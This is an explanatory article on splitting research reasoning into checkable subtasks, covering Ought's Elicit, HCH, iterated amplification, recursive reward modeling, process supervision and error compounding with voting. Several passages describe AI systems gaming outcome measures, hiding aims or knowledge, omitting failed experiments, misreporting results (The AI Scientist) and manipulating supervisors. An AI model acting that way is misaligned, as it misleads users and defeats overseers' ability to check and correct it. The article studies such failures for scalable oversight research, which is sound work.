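# Breaking Reasoning into Checkable Steps for AI-Assisted Research

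## What it means to split reasoning into checkable steps

Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks and combining their results into an answer. The combining step is called recomposition. In research, the task is usually a question about published evidence, and the subtasks are jobs such as finding papers, judging one study or reading a number from a table. Each subtask goes to a person or a language model (a program trained to predict text), with only the material needed for that subtask. The non-profit research lab Ought uses the term factored cognition for complex thinking done through many small, mostly independent subtasks. Ought's short primer *Factored Cognition* presents this approach as a way to make a model's reasoning explicit so that people can supervise it more easily.

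Much of the interest in decomposition comes from scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge without help. Someone who cannot judge whether a long review of the medical literature is right may still be able to check whether one trial had a placebo group. If small judgments like this can be combined into a sound judgment of the whole, people could supervise systems that know more than they do. This may not work, and much of the research on decomposition is about when it does.

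### Why a fluent answer is hard to check

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could answer a research question in coherent prose. Byun and Stuhlmüller, the founders of the research assistant Elicit, pointed out in an essay for the OECD that the researcher had no way to gauge whether such an answer was legitimate. Research systems now search the web and attach citations, but this helps less than one might expect. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main burden of checking a report is working out which passage supports which sentence, what the system ignored and where the evidence conflicts.

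*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often cited pages support the claims they are cited for. The researchers had 14 models write cited reports, then retrieved the cited pages and used another model, calibrated against human review, to judge the citations. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the stated facts in only 39–77% of cases. When the researchers let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

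Newer systems also have a subtler fault, which Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) describe in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. Smoothing is drawing a conclusion that some of the evidence supports but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. A smoothed claim can pass a check against each of its citations. They tested seven systems on four sets of questions, and at least 22% of claims were materially smoothed for every combination of system and question set. A language model did the scoring, and a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its flags, so the true rate may be somewhat lower. One likely cause is that the systems seldom read what they cite. On one set of questions, GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%.

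Readers do not make up for this. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and showed them answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random pages, though they trusted answers with real citations most. They checked a citation in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.77%. The answers were only three sentences long and participants chose their own questions, so a researcher with something at stake may well check more.

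### One question in six steps

In an essay on supervising AI systems, Ought used the example of a person who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them. Suppose this person is tired but not anemic. They first specify what kind of iron they would take, what benefit they hope for, and what finding would settle the decision. Then they search for papers. They check whether each paper addresses their question in people like them, whether it is a randomized controlled trial (a study that assigns treatment by chance) or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. They discard any paper that fails a check and combine the rest into a summary. If no papers remain, they broaden the question and search again.

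Ought concedes that this is far from a great process. It is an informal version of a systematic review, a literature review that follows a fixed, published procedure for search, screening, extraction and synthesis.

A fluent answer to the same question might be one paragraph with four citations, concluding that iron reduces tiredness. An error in any of the six steps could have made that paragraph wrong, and each step leaves a different record.

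| Step | An error that could enter | What a checker would see |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify | The question turns into "does iron help people with anemia?" | The original question beside the reworded one |
| Search | The search terms miss trials that report side effects | The terms and the papers found, but not the papers missed |
| Judge each study | A trial in anemic patients passes as "similar to me" | The verdict beside the passage it rests on |
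| Discard | One wrong "no" removes a sound trial | The discarded papers, each with the answer that removed it |
| Synthesize | Two small trials with mixed results become "iron reduces tiredness" | The retained findings beside the summary |
| Relax and repeat | The looser question no longer fits the person | Both versions of the question, with the papers each one kept |

The judging step can be split further. James Brady of Ought gave the example of the question "Was this a double-blind study?", which can be broken down into whether the participants were blinded, then whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs mention placebos. In the final step, a model only has to decide whether one paragraph states that there was a placebo. It might return a confidence level and the relevant phrases, which a reader can check in seconds.

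Search is much harder to check because a list of papers doesn't show what is missing from it. In a 2022 question-and-answer session with Ought, one user reported that Elicit had missed studies, which the user could tell only from already knowing the fields well. The user asked for some indication of what Elicit was searching.

If the first step is wrong, the answer can be wrong even when every later step is correct. Rasheed and colleagues describe such a case from The AI Scientist, an automated research system that was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but required more computation, and the finished manuscript presented this as improved efficiency. The system's automated reviewer compared the results with the methods but not with the original objective.

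The sources themselves may also be false. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 5,933 misleading documents and found that research agents could adopt their false conclusions, even though models asked to verify the documents consistently recognized them as misleading. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so the researchers recommended checking evidence as it enters the research process, which is the judging step in the iron example. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no current benchmark follows the full chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage cited, to the reliability of the source.

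The records do allow a local test, in which a checker compares each output with the inputs that produced it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, applied such a test to three open-source research systems made of several components. In Nvidia's AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the component that assembles the report, and most of those were citation errors. The reports alone could not have shown where the errors arose. An execution trace logs every model call with its inputs and outputs, but Rasheed and colleagues stress that a checker also needs a link from each claim to the passage that supports it, which ordinary logs leave out.

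### Separate contexts and a single chain of thought

A language model can also work through steps on its own by writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A model given the iron question might go through all six steps in one long passage, which would look much like the record of a decomposed process.

The difference is what text the model has available at each point. In a chain of thought, it writes each line with all the earlier lines available, including its first guesses and any conclusion it already favors. When it rates a trial "low risk of bias", the rating may partly reflect the trial's agreement with that conclusion, and a reader cannot tell how much. The written reasoning may also not match the process that produced the answer, and the degree to which it does is called its faithfulness.

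When each subtask has its own context, the model that judges the trial receives only the trial and the criteria, so a draft conclusion cannot sway it. A checker can rerun that subtask, or give the same material to a different model or a person, and compare the verdicts. The reasoning within the subtask is as opaque as before, since the model may write a chain of thought there too, but the question is now much smaller.

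A drawback of isolation is that whoever judges a single trial will not know that the person asking is not anemic unless the clarifying step passed that on. In an early progress report, Ought expected true isolation to make decomposition harder than when one person does the whole breakdown, and planned an experiment to measure how much harder.

### Three benefits that need separate evidence

People recommend decomposition because a reader can inspect the steps, because the answer is more often right, and because the system is safer to train. A system can have any of these benefits without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

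To test whether intermediate steps help readers inspect an answer, researchers could give people answers with known errors, with and without the steps, and measure how many errors they find and how long it takes. Showing that the steps are available is not enough, as the low rate of checking in the experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests.

Visible steps can also often be wrong. In AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences from the component that writes research notes, and most of these were statements that its inputs did not support. Components that summarized a single document made far fewer mistakes, with a rate of 0.9% in one system. These figures come from an automated judge that matched human labels 76% of the time. Inspection did suggest a fix. When the researchers replaced the notes with excerpts from the original pages, the share of claims supported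 by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but the standard errors were about four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Showing that decomposition itself makes answers more accurate would require comparing it with a single attempt at the same questions, using similar amounts of computing. Decomposition could also improve accuracy without making the reasoning easier to check, if a system hid its subtasks and returned only the final answer.

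The safety argument is about how systems are trained. Outcome supervision judges or rewards a system only by its final result, while process supervision judges or rewards its individual steps. For a system that gives advice about iron, a developer could use outcome supervision by training it on users' ratings of the final paragraph, or process supervision by comparing its answer to "was this trial randomized?" with an expert's. Many systems fall between the two. Ought's example is WebGPT, which splits question-answering into steps but learns its search strategy from ratings of the finished answers.

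Ought gave two reasons to prefer process supervision. It works when outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as a policy's effects over decades. It also gives the system no outcome measure to game. A system trained only to get high ratings will eventually, if it is capable enough, find ways to get them that its developers would not want. Labeling the parts of a system does not prevent this. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, contains a network that looks like a model of the game world, but training adjusts all the program's parts together for reward, so that network does not have to represent anything a person would recognize.

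There are good objections to process supervision. In the 2022 session, one participant worried that the models doing the subtasks could have bad aims. Ought answered that small models with limited memory have less room to hide knowledge, but conceded that developers could not avoid end-to-end training altogether. A supervisor can also approve a wrong step that looks right. And Ought acknowledged that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had displaced more structured ones. Only training experiments that compare the two kinds of reward can settle how much process supervision improves safety, and the accuracy of a finished literature-review tool has little bearing on that question.

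### From experiments with people to Elicit

Ought began by testing decomposition on people. Its first prototypes were Mosaic, a web app for building trees of questions and sub-questions, and Patchwork, a command-line program designed for several users and for automation. Ought wanted to see whether people could answer hard questions when each person handled a small piece without knowing the larger problem. The results would be relevant to training proposals such as iterated amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has help from copies of the model.

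*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) summarizes a study in which each participant saw one step of a short argument about a movie review. Participants caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed so often that Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Wei Dai later commented on the post that he found the experiments inconclusive and asked why no further updates had followed.

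Ought finished this line of work at the end of 2019 and turned to software. Elicit started as a forecasting tool. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) describes a plan for the software to take over more and more of the reasoning while users kept judging the parts, even where they could not judge the whole. Ought came to think that forecasters often needed good research more than they needed forecasting tools, and in December 2020 it announced research features based on GPT-3.

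Ought soon focused on literature review. According to Ought's *Elicit*, a 2022 progress report, about 30% of the researchers signing up had named it as what they most needed help with. Systematic reviews also gave Ought an explicit procedure to copy and a benchmark to measure against. The first version combined about ten subtasks, including search, summary, classification and extraction. Even when asked only to answer a question in one sentence from an abstract, models sometimes made things up. The first round of extra training made this worse, but later rounds improved it.

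In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Most of the staff moved to the new company, which had raised $9 million. By Elicit's own count, over 200,000 researchers used it each month. Ought kept an equity stake and expected its own operations to be minimal for the next few years.

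## Proposals for supervising AI through subtasks

Ought's early experiments grew out of a thought experiment described in 2016 by Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this arrangement HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

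HCH is useful only if Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the others into simpler ones. If he passed every question on unchanged, the chain would never end. Suppose someone asks him to prove a mathematical conjecture. He can't, but he sees that it would follow from three smaller results, so he asks the machine to prove each one. The copy working on one of these may split it again, and so on until a copy can prove its piece outright. The copies then pass their proofs back up, and Hugh assembles them. Each copy exchanges messages only with the copy above it and the copies below it, so separate branches may prove the same result thousands of times.

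Nobody could build HCH, but Christiano used it to define the target as what a person would conclude with unlimited help from people who share that person's judgment and values. A buildable version replaces the perfect copies with a model that predicts what Hugh would say after consulting the same model. This version can't be more capable than the model, and Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable. He also thought that a more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

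The definition also allows more than one set of answers if questions can lead back to one another in a circle. In some of these sets, every copy holds the same false belief because the copies it consults hold it.

Estimates of what HCH could do vary widely. A tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions, contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. One guess in the early discussion of HCH was that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. A skeptic answered that one day is too short to become fluent even in calculus. They disagreed about whether many short efforts can replace the understanding one person builds over years. Most later arguments about decomposition also involve this question.

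### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method. They argued that a developer needs some signal of how well a model is doing. For a task such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, people cannot reliably demonstrate or recognize the best answer, and the results take about ten years to arrive. The method builds a signal for hard questions from answers to easier ones.

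It involves a person, H, and a model, X. The loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a question from the set that X should learn to answer.
2. H asks a subquestion and X answers it. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. H uses the subanswers to answer the original question.
4. A second model learns from records of these sessions to predict what H asks and concludes. It then stands in for H to produce most of the training data.
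5. X learns to give the final answer directly from the original question.
6. The sessions continue with the improved X.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the loop as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that model.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that H can handle without help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones that X has learned to answer, and X learns the new answers too. As long as H and several copies of X do better together than X does alone, X has something better to imitate. If everything works, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

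The finished model has learned to go straight from question to answer without the tree of subtasks, and Christiano and colleagues expected that it would generally not follow the steps H used. Someone who asks it about iron supplements might get one paragraph and no record of subtasks. Decomposition in this method helps produce good training answers to questions that H could not answer alone, but it does not make the finished model's answers easier to inspect.

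Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems. In one, the model received a rule σ that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and had to say where item x ends up after many applications of the rule. The decomposition halves the number of applications:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

H applies the rule 20 times by asking X where x goes after ten applications, and then where that result goes after ten more. If the number of applications is odd, H adds a single application, which it can look up. The other problems included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a variable defined by a chain of other variables.

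The researchers compared amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification solved the problems with at worst a modest slowdown, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification required only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the decomposer, depending on the problem, because learning to split a problem was much easier than learning to solve it.

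These results show that the loop can work without any outside measure of whether the answers are right. They don't test the harder part, which is whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, because a hand-written program stood in for H and already had a correct way to split every problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

Their argument that people can do so relies on examples such as the transit system. H could ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong with each. A copy of X could break down the question of usefulness by asking which groups of riders each design serves badly and how often delays would occur. H would still have to decide how much a risk of delay matters compared with a lower price, and X is supposed to learn such value judgments along with the facts.

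The split does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of X do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. The improvement can be small, but it has to occur in every round. If extra copies stop helping at some level of ability, training stalls there.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought used a thought experiment to explain what this approach assumes. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. If the question is about a field of physics you have never heard of, you probably won't have time to learn enough. Then you are allowed to delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you see its answer at once. If each copy gets 100 assistants too, you have 10,100 assistants and more than 2,500 hours of work, though nobody has thought for more than 15 minutes.

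The factored cognition hypothesis is that trees of this kind can do sophisticated learning and reasoning, even though the people in them do not know the overall task. In its strongest form, the hypothesis covers any task.

The strong form has two versions, both of which involve splitting a claim into smaller claims, plus the claim that together they imply the original. Splitting the smaller claims in turn, until a person can check each piece directly, produces a tree. In the weaker version, such a tree exists for every correct answer. This might be enough for debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, because a capable debater could supply the tree. HCH needs the stronger version, in which the people inside it can also find the right splits themselves. This requires much more, since a proof that is easy to check line by line can still be very hard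 to find.

Ought described the contributions as "mostly context-free", meaning that each subtask must be self-contained. The question must include everything the recipient needs, since the recipient remembers nothing from earlier subtasks, and the answer must be usable by someone who did not see the work behind it. In chess, "how good is it to move the bishop to e5?" can have a one-word answer. But a player who studies the position for an hour learns many things that do not fit into a short message, and a colleague who takes over would be missing most of them.

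Some material, such as a book, is also too long to include in a question. Ought's web app Mosaic therefore supported pointers, which are references that a recipient can open when needed. A pointer gives the recipient access to the whole book, but someone still has to know which part matters. Ought (2020) had people judge single steps of an argument, and these judges often failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

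An exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook is a hard case for the hypothesis. A student who reaches it has solved dozens of easier exercises and has a feel for the concepts. A tree of people who have not read the book and have 15 minutes each would have to replace that feel with definitions and results they write down for one another, and nobody knows how well this can work.

### Recursive reward modeling

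*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed splitting up the evaluation of the answer, rather than the question as in iterated amplification. In ordinary reward modeling, a user gives feedback on what an AI agent has done, and a separate model learns to predict this feedback. The agent then trains by trial and error to get high scores from that model. This method fails when the user can no longer tell good results from bad ones.

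One proposal is to have agents trained earlier help the user judge later ones. The user trains a first agent on tasks simple enough to judge alone. That agent helps the user evaluate a second agent on harder tasks, the second helps with a third, and so on. If the agent being trained writes novels, for example, assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops, so the user would not have to read every draft in full. If it runs experiments and writes research papers, an assistant could check whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper reports them accurately.

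This approach depends on the assumption that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues supported this assumption with an analogy from computer science. With known methods, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They wrote the basic setup as ∃x φ(x), which means that some x passes the test φ. The agent proposes x and the user applies the test. With an assistant, this becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), which means that some x passes the test for every y. The agent proposes x, the assistant responds with y, and the user judges the two together. Each further assistant adds another layer and brings harder problems within reach.

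The analogy holds only if the user applies the test correctly at the end, which people often fail to do. It also fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare "yes" is as hard as working out the answer. Leike and colleagues suggested asking for an explanation as well, since an explanation is usually easier to judge than to produce. This helps only if readers can tell a sound explanation from one that is merely persuasive.

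The evaluation also has to be complete. If no assistant checks whether a research agent reported only its successful experiments, the agent may learn to leave out the failed ones. Leike and colleagues proposed that one agent list what to check while another looks for omissions.

They compared recursive reward modeling with training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning, using the question "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?" An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year and how long shops store them. A model trained on the expert's reasoning learns to ask these questions and combine the answers. An agent trained with recursive reward modeling can reach its number by any method. The user judges the result with help, and can choose to comment on the reasoning too. In the terms of the previous section, recursive reward modeling is outcome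 supervision with a decomposed evaluation, so a developer can rely heavily on decomposition without supervising the steps by which the system reaches its answers.

### The 2022 case for supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wanted to keep the steps in the finished system. In a 2022 essay for Ought, they argued for building AI out of components whose roles people understand and training each component on how well it performs its role.

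They pointed out that people already trust many results because of the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and its plan for unfolding in space were well understood. Archaeologists date the oldest stone tools from the surrounding sediment, which they date from traces that the Earth's magnetic field left in its minerals. They have no known date to check the result against. Both examples still rely partly on outcomes, since engineers test modules before launch and geologists calibrate their methods. The examples support the idea that tests of the parts can sometimes replace a test of the whole.

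In this essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that some outcomes arrive too late to learn from. They concluded that if developers can train only on outcomes, AI will improve faster at persuasion than at planning and policy, because it is easy to collect data on whether a video keeps someone watching or a short conversation changes someone's mind. Ought proposed reducing long-term questions to short tasks that people can demonstrate or judge now. For example, an AI adviser on hiring and product launches could learn from decisions that a supervisor endorses in advance, after studying them with AI tools, rather than from later profits.

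They also explained why outcome measures can be gamed. Nobody knows how to write down an objective such as "avoid side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers use measures that cannot fully separate good results from results that only seem good. If a capable system can raise its score more easily by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing its job, training will eventually push it in that direction.

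The proposals differ in what they split and in what a person can examine afterward:

| Proposal | What is split | What the system learns from | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCH | The question | Nothing, since it is a thought experiment | Every exchange in the tree, in principle |
| Iterated amplification | The question | Answers from a person helped by the model | The training sessions, but no steps in the finished model |
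| Recursive reward modeling | The evaluation | A person's judgment of results, made with AI help | The evaluation, but not necessarily the agent's reasoning |
| Process supervision | The question | Judgments or demonstrations of each step | The steps of the finished system |

Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that developers could almost always do better on any single measure of performance with end-to-end training, which adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result. A team might start with one component that finds relevant passages and another that summarizes them. If the team then tunes both for users' ratings, the first may start to choose passages that lead to summaries users rate highly. Nobody can then interpret that component separately, even though it is still labeled as finding relevant passages.

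They also described how a system might resist the pull toward end-to-end training. Any change to the system would need a written justification, and a separate component would reject changes that blurred the components' roles. They admitted that this resistance would work under much narrower conditions than the pull does, because it needs a fairly clear line between components that have their own role and those that do not. In 2022 most software still used machine learning only for small steps such as ranking search results, so they considered process-based systems ahead. They also thought a small amount of outcome-based training would be acceptable as long as most of the system remained process-based.

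### Whether insight divides into pieces

Some thinking may not split into short tasks. Leike and colleagues raised this as a difficulty for learning from human behavior. The crucial step in solving a problem might be an analogy with a problem in another field, and a record of what the person did may show little of that step.

Part of the difficulty is that a person's knowledge is always available to them. A programmer may believe that Python programs run the same way on Windows and Mac, except for file paths. When a file path comes up, the programmer remembers the exception without looking for it. In a factored system, whoever knew about file paths may have answered another subquestion an hour ago and left. The hard part is often for someone else to realize that the question is worth asking.

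Good splits also tend to come from people who understand the problem. Researchers who have worked on a topic for years know which questions matter and have developed concepts that make the answers short. A newcomer with 15 minutes may not recognize which parts of the problem are separate.

Supporters answer that the tree can first spend some of its effort on the question "how should we approach this problem?", and can split that question too. They add that a very large tree might solve problems without anything that looks like insight, by trying vast numbers of approaches and keeping the ones that succeed. If everyone has two assistants, a tree with 99 levels below the top contains about 10³⁰ people. The training loop could approximate it in 99 rounds if each round reproduced its target perfectly.

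But trying many approaches helps only if someone in the tree of subtasks can recognize success, and real training is imperfect. In toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each additional level of depth because a deeper question required several correct subanswers.

Christiano and colleagues accepted that solving the parts of a problem independently can be far less efficient than considering it as a whole, but argued that the trained model can learn shortcuts that treat the whole problem at once. The tree only has to produce good answers for the model to learn from. This makes amplification more plausible as a way to train capable models, but the shortcuts would be as hard to inspect as those of any other model.

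The appeal to enormous trees also limits how much experiments with people can show, because a few dozen participants working for a few hours each can't approximate 10³⁰ people. Some supporters accept that a small group would probably fail at the hardest exercises in a textbook none of its members had read, unless it had extra help such as stored answers to common subquestions. They think iterated amplification could still work. They say Ought picked very hard tasks because success would have supported the safety argument, not because failure would have refuted it.

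Failures can also have ordinary causes. An organizer of one experiment discussed in *solving math problems by relay* reported that groups found the problems difficult. The organizer could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software caused the difficulty, and concluded little about the larger question.

This is a reasonable way to choose experiments, but it makes the hypothesis hard to disprove. If no failure at a feasible scale counts against it, confidence in it has to come from argument. Failures are more informative when researchers can find the cause. A better version of the software may fix failures caused by clumsy software, but if people fail because nobody could have known which context to pass on, a larger tree may fail in the same way.

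Examples of success are similarly limited as evidence. Assembly lines show that some work divides well, but a skeptic can still doubt that every necessary part of a hard research problem divides well.

### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Even if the work can be divided into subtasks, a system made of careful people or well-behaved models might give harmful answers. Suppose someone deep inside HCH ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with an argument attached. If the argument is persuasive enough, the person above passes it on, whether or not it is true. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those people felt most compelled to pass on. This could happen even if nobody in the tree meant any harm. Keeping answers short would leave less room for such arguments, but also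 less room for useful detail.

Supporters and critics both draw some evidence from human organizations. Christiano and colleagues noted that organizations often do much better than individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests. Copies of one model, trained only to solve the problem they receive, should have neither. Critics reply that coordination is hard even when people share goals. In a 20-person start-up where everyone wants the company to succeed, people still have trouble working together, partly because each person knows about costs and obstacles that the others can't see. Nobody has established how much organizational failure comes from conflicting interests and how much from scattered information, so the comparison doesn't show how well a tree of copies would work.

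For recursive reward modeling, Leike and colleagues sketched an argument like a proof by induction. If the first agent does what the user intends, and each such agent helps enough to train the next one properly, then every agent in the series is safe. The argument works only if small mistakes by one agent do not become larger in the next, and they left this as an open question. The *overview of 11 proposals* discusses a further safeguard for amplification, in which the person and the model together inspect the model being trained whenever it changes. A skilled system might also construct an argument with a flaw that isn't visible in any single step, a problem discussed in the next section.

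Under process supervision, a component could still produce a sensible-looking proposal for reasons unrelated to the ones it gives. Ought replies that small models have less room to hide things. Using small models reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Another version of process supervision allows long stretches of hidden reasoning but restricts what the system learns from. Suppose a system works in isolation for five hours and then proposes sending an email. A supervisor judges the proposal, and the system learns only from that judgment, not from what happens after the email is sent. Training would never reward the system for gaining money or influence through an email, which removes one important way training could teach it to seek power.

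Supervising a system by judging its proposals leaves other dangers in place. The system still benefits from proposals that look better than they are, and its explanations could gradually become manipulative where the supervisor cannot check them. It may also develop aims of its own. To predict what a supervisor will approve, it has to anticipate the consequences the supervisor cares about, and it could come to pursue some of them for their own sake. Training would not remove such aims as long as they led to proposals that supervisors liked. A capable system might then propose a harmless-looking step that begins a plan nobody had approved. Preventing this would probably require some way to examine or shape the system's aims, which judging its proposals does not provide.

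### Whether the method can compete

Leike and colleagues wanted any solution to be economical, because developers will be tempted to build unsafe systems if safe ones cost more or perform worse. They thought imitating expert reasoning could give people better insight into a system, and more reason to trust it, than recursive reward modeling would, but they doubted it could always compete. A system that copies an expert's steps depends on the quality of those steps, while one judged on results may find better ones.

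AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the standard example. No human would have recommended its 37th move in one game, yet that move turned the game in its favor. A program rewarded only for moves that experts endorsed in advance would have been unlikely to learn it. Leike and colleagues made a related point about training an agent with feedback on each action. A user could teach an agent to do a backflip without being able to do one, but would have to work out which actions lead to good results. This limits what the agent can discover and makes the user responsible for foreseeing long-term harm.

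Checking steps can take a lot of work even when the steps are not surprising. For example, an AI system designing an airplane might propose to ask a supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel bolts. To judge whether this is an excellent question or a waste of time, a supervisor would need to know a good deal about metallurgy and the design so far. Recognizing that the question is reasonable is not enough, since thousands of equally reasonable questions would not help the project. If the supervisor has to know as much as the system does, checking a step could take nearly as much work as redoing the project up to that point.

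AI assistance could reduce this cost, which is the purpose of amplification. Stuhlmüller and Byun did not expect process supervision to be adopted everywhere. They thought that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would switch to process supervision for the most important uses, as long as someone had already worked out how to build process-supervised systems well.

Some subtasks are also much harder to check than others. Judging which trial to run next may require knowing the whole field. Literature review contains many subtasks that are easy to check, such as whether a trial had a placebo group, so process supervision is much easier to use there than in open-ended research.

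## How errors spread through a chain of subtasks

Easy subtasks can still add up to a wrong answer, because small error rates compound. Suppose an answer depends on n steps that must all be right, and each step is right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole chain then succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps at 99% each:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A reader who spot-checks this chain will find nearly every step correct, even though the final answer is wrong more often than right. Rating the chain by its least reliable step would put its reliability at 99%. For the final answer to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.95% of the time.

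### Voting on each step

One remedy is to have three models attempt each step separately and take the majority answer. A step is then right if at least two of the three attempts are right:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.970299 + 0.029403 = 0.999702

Over 100 steps, 0.999702¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97. Tripling the number of model calls raises the success rate from 37% to 97%.

The vote has to happen at every step. If three models each ran the whole chain and voted only on the final answer, they would use the same number of calls, but at least two of them would finish without an error only 30% of the time. This is a good argument for decomposition, which lets a system correct errors before they affect later steps.

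The calculation assumes that the three attempts fail independently, which is often false in research. If a trial's abstract misreports a figure from its own results table, three models that read the abstract will all return the wrong figure, and the vote will be unanimous. Suppose each attempt still has a 1% error rate, but some of those errors come from steps where every attempt makes the same mistake:

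| Share of errors common to all attempts | 100 steps, three votes each | 100 steps, unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| One fifth | 80% | 82% |
| Half | 60% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% |

Once the attempts share half their errors, extra votes add almost nothing. It would help more to give the attempts different material, such as the results table instead of the abstract, or to use a different kind of model.

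### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that attempted the whole puzzle alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

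The researchers made each subtask as small as possible, so that one model call produces one move. The model receives a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next call. The model receives no earlier moves, so a long history cannot confuse it.

For each move, the system collects answers until one answer leads every other by k votes. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

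1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of completing the puzzle is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would complete the 20-disk puzzle about 34% of the time, and a lead of four about 99% of the time. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes.

The expected cost is approximately

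c · s · k / (pᵐ⁻¹ · (2p − 1))

where c is the price of generating one step, s is the number of steps and m is the number of steps in each call. The cost is lowest when m = 1. With longer calls, two answers count as the same vote only if all m moves match, which soon becomes rare. At p = 0.99, the factor pᵐ⁻¹ multiplies the cost by 2.7 for calls of 100 moves and by about 23,000 for calls of 1,000 moves.

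Before counting votes, the system also discards answers that are too long or badly formatted and asks the model again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model tends to produce such answers when its reasoning has gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Replacing the discarded answers adds to the cost, so the cost formula is divided by the share of answers kept.

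Discarding long answers barely changed the average error rate because they were so rare. The main benefit was fewer shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. They were both wrong much more often when the system accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting. Even with the stricter rules, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

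With a required lead of three votes, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. The experiment shows that a long chain of subtasks can succeed even when each step is slightly unreliable.

### Why research is harder than the puzzle

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (carrying out a plan) from insight (coming up with one). Their experiment tested execution, since every prompt contained the strategy and the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a step. In research, someone first has to work out which questions to ask.

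They could also measure the error rate before they started, because they knew the right move in every position. They used it to choose a model and decide how many votes to require. To get a similar estimate for a subtask such as judging a trial's risk of bias, a developer would need expert judgments on a sample of trials, and experts may disagree.

Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its accuracy to about 23%. This can happen on some subtasks even when the model's average accuracy is good, since a few misleading papers may lead it to the same wrong answer every time.

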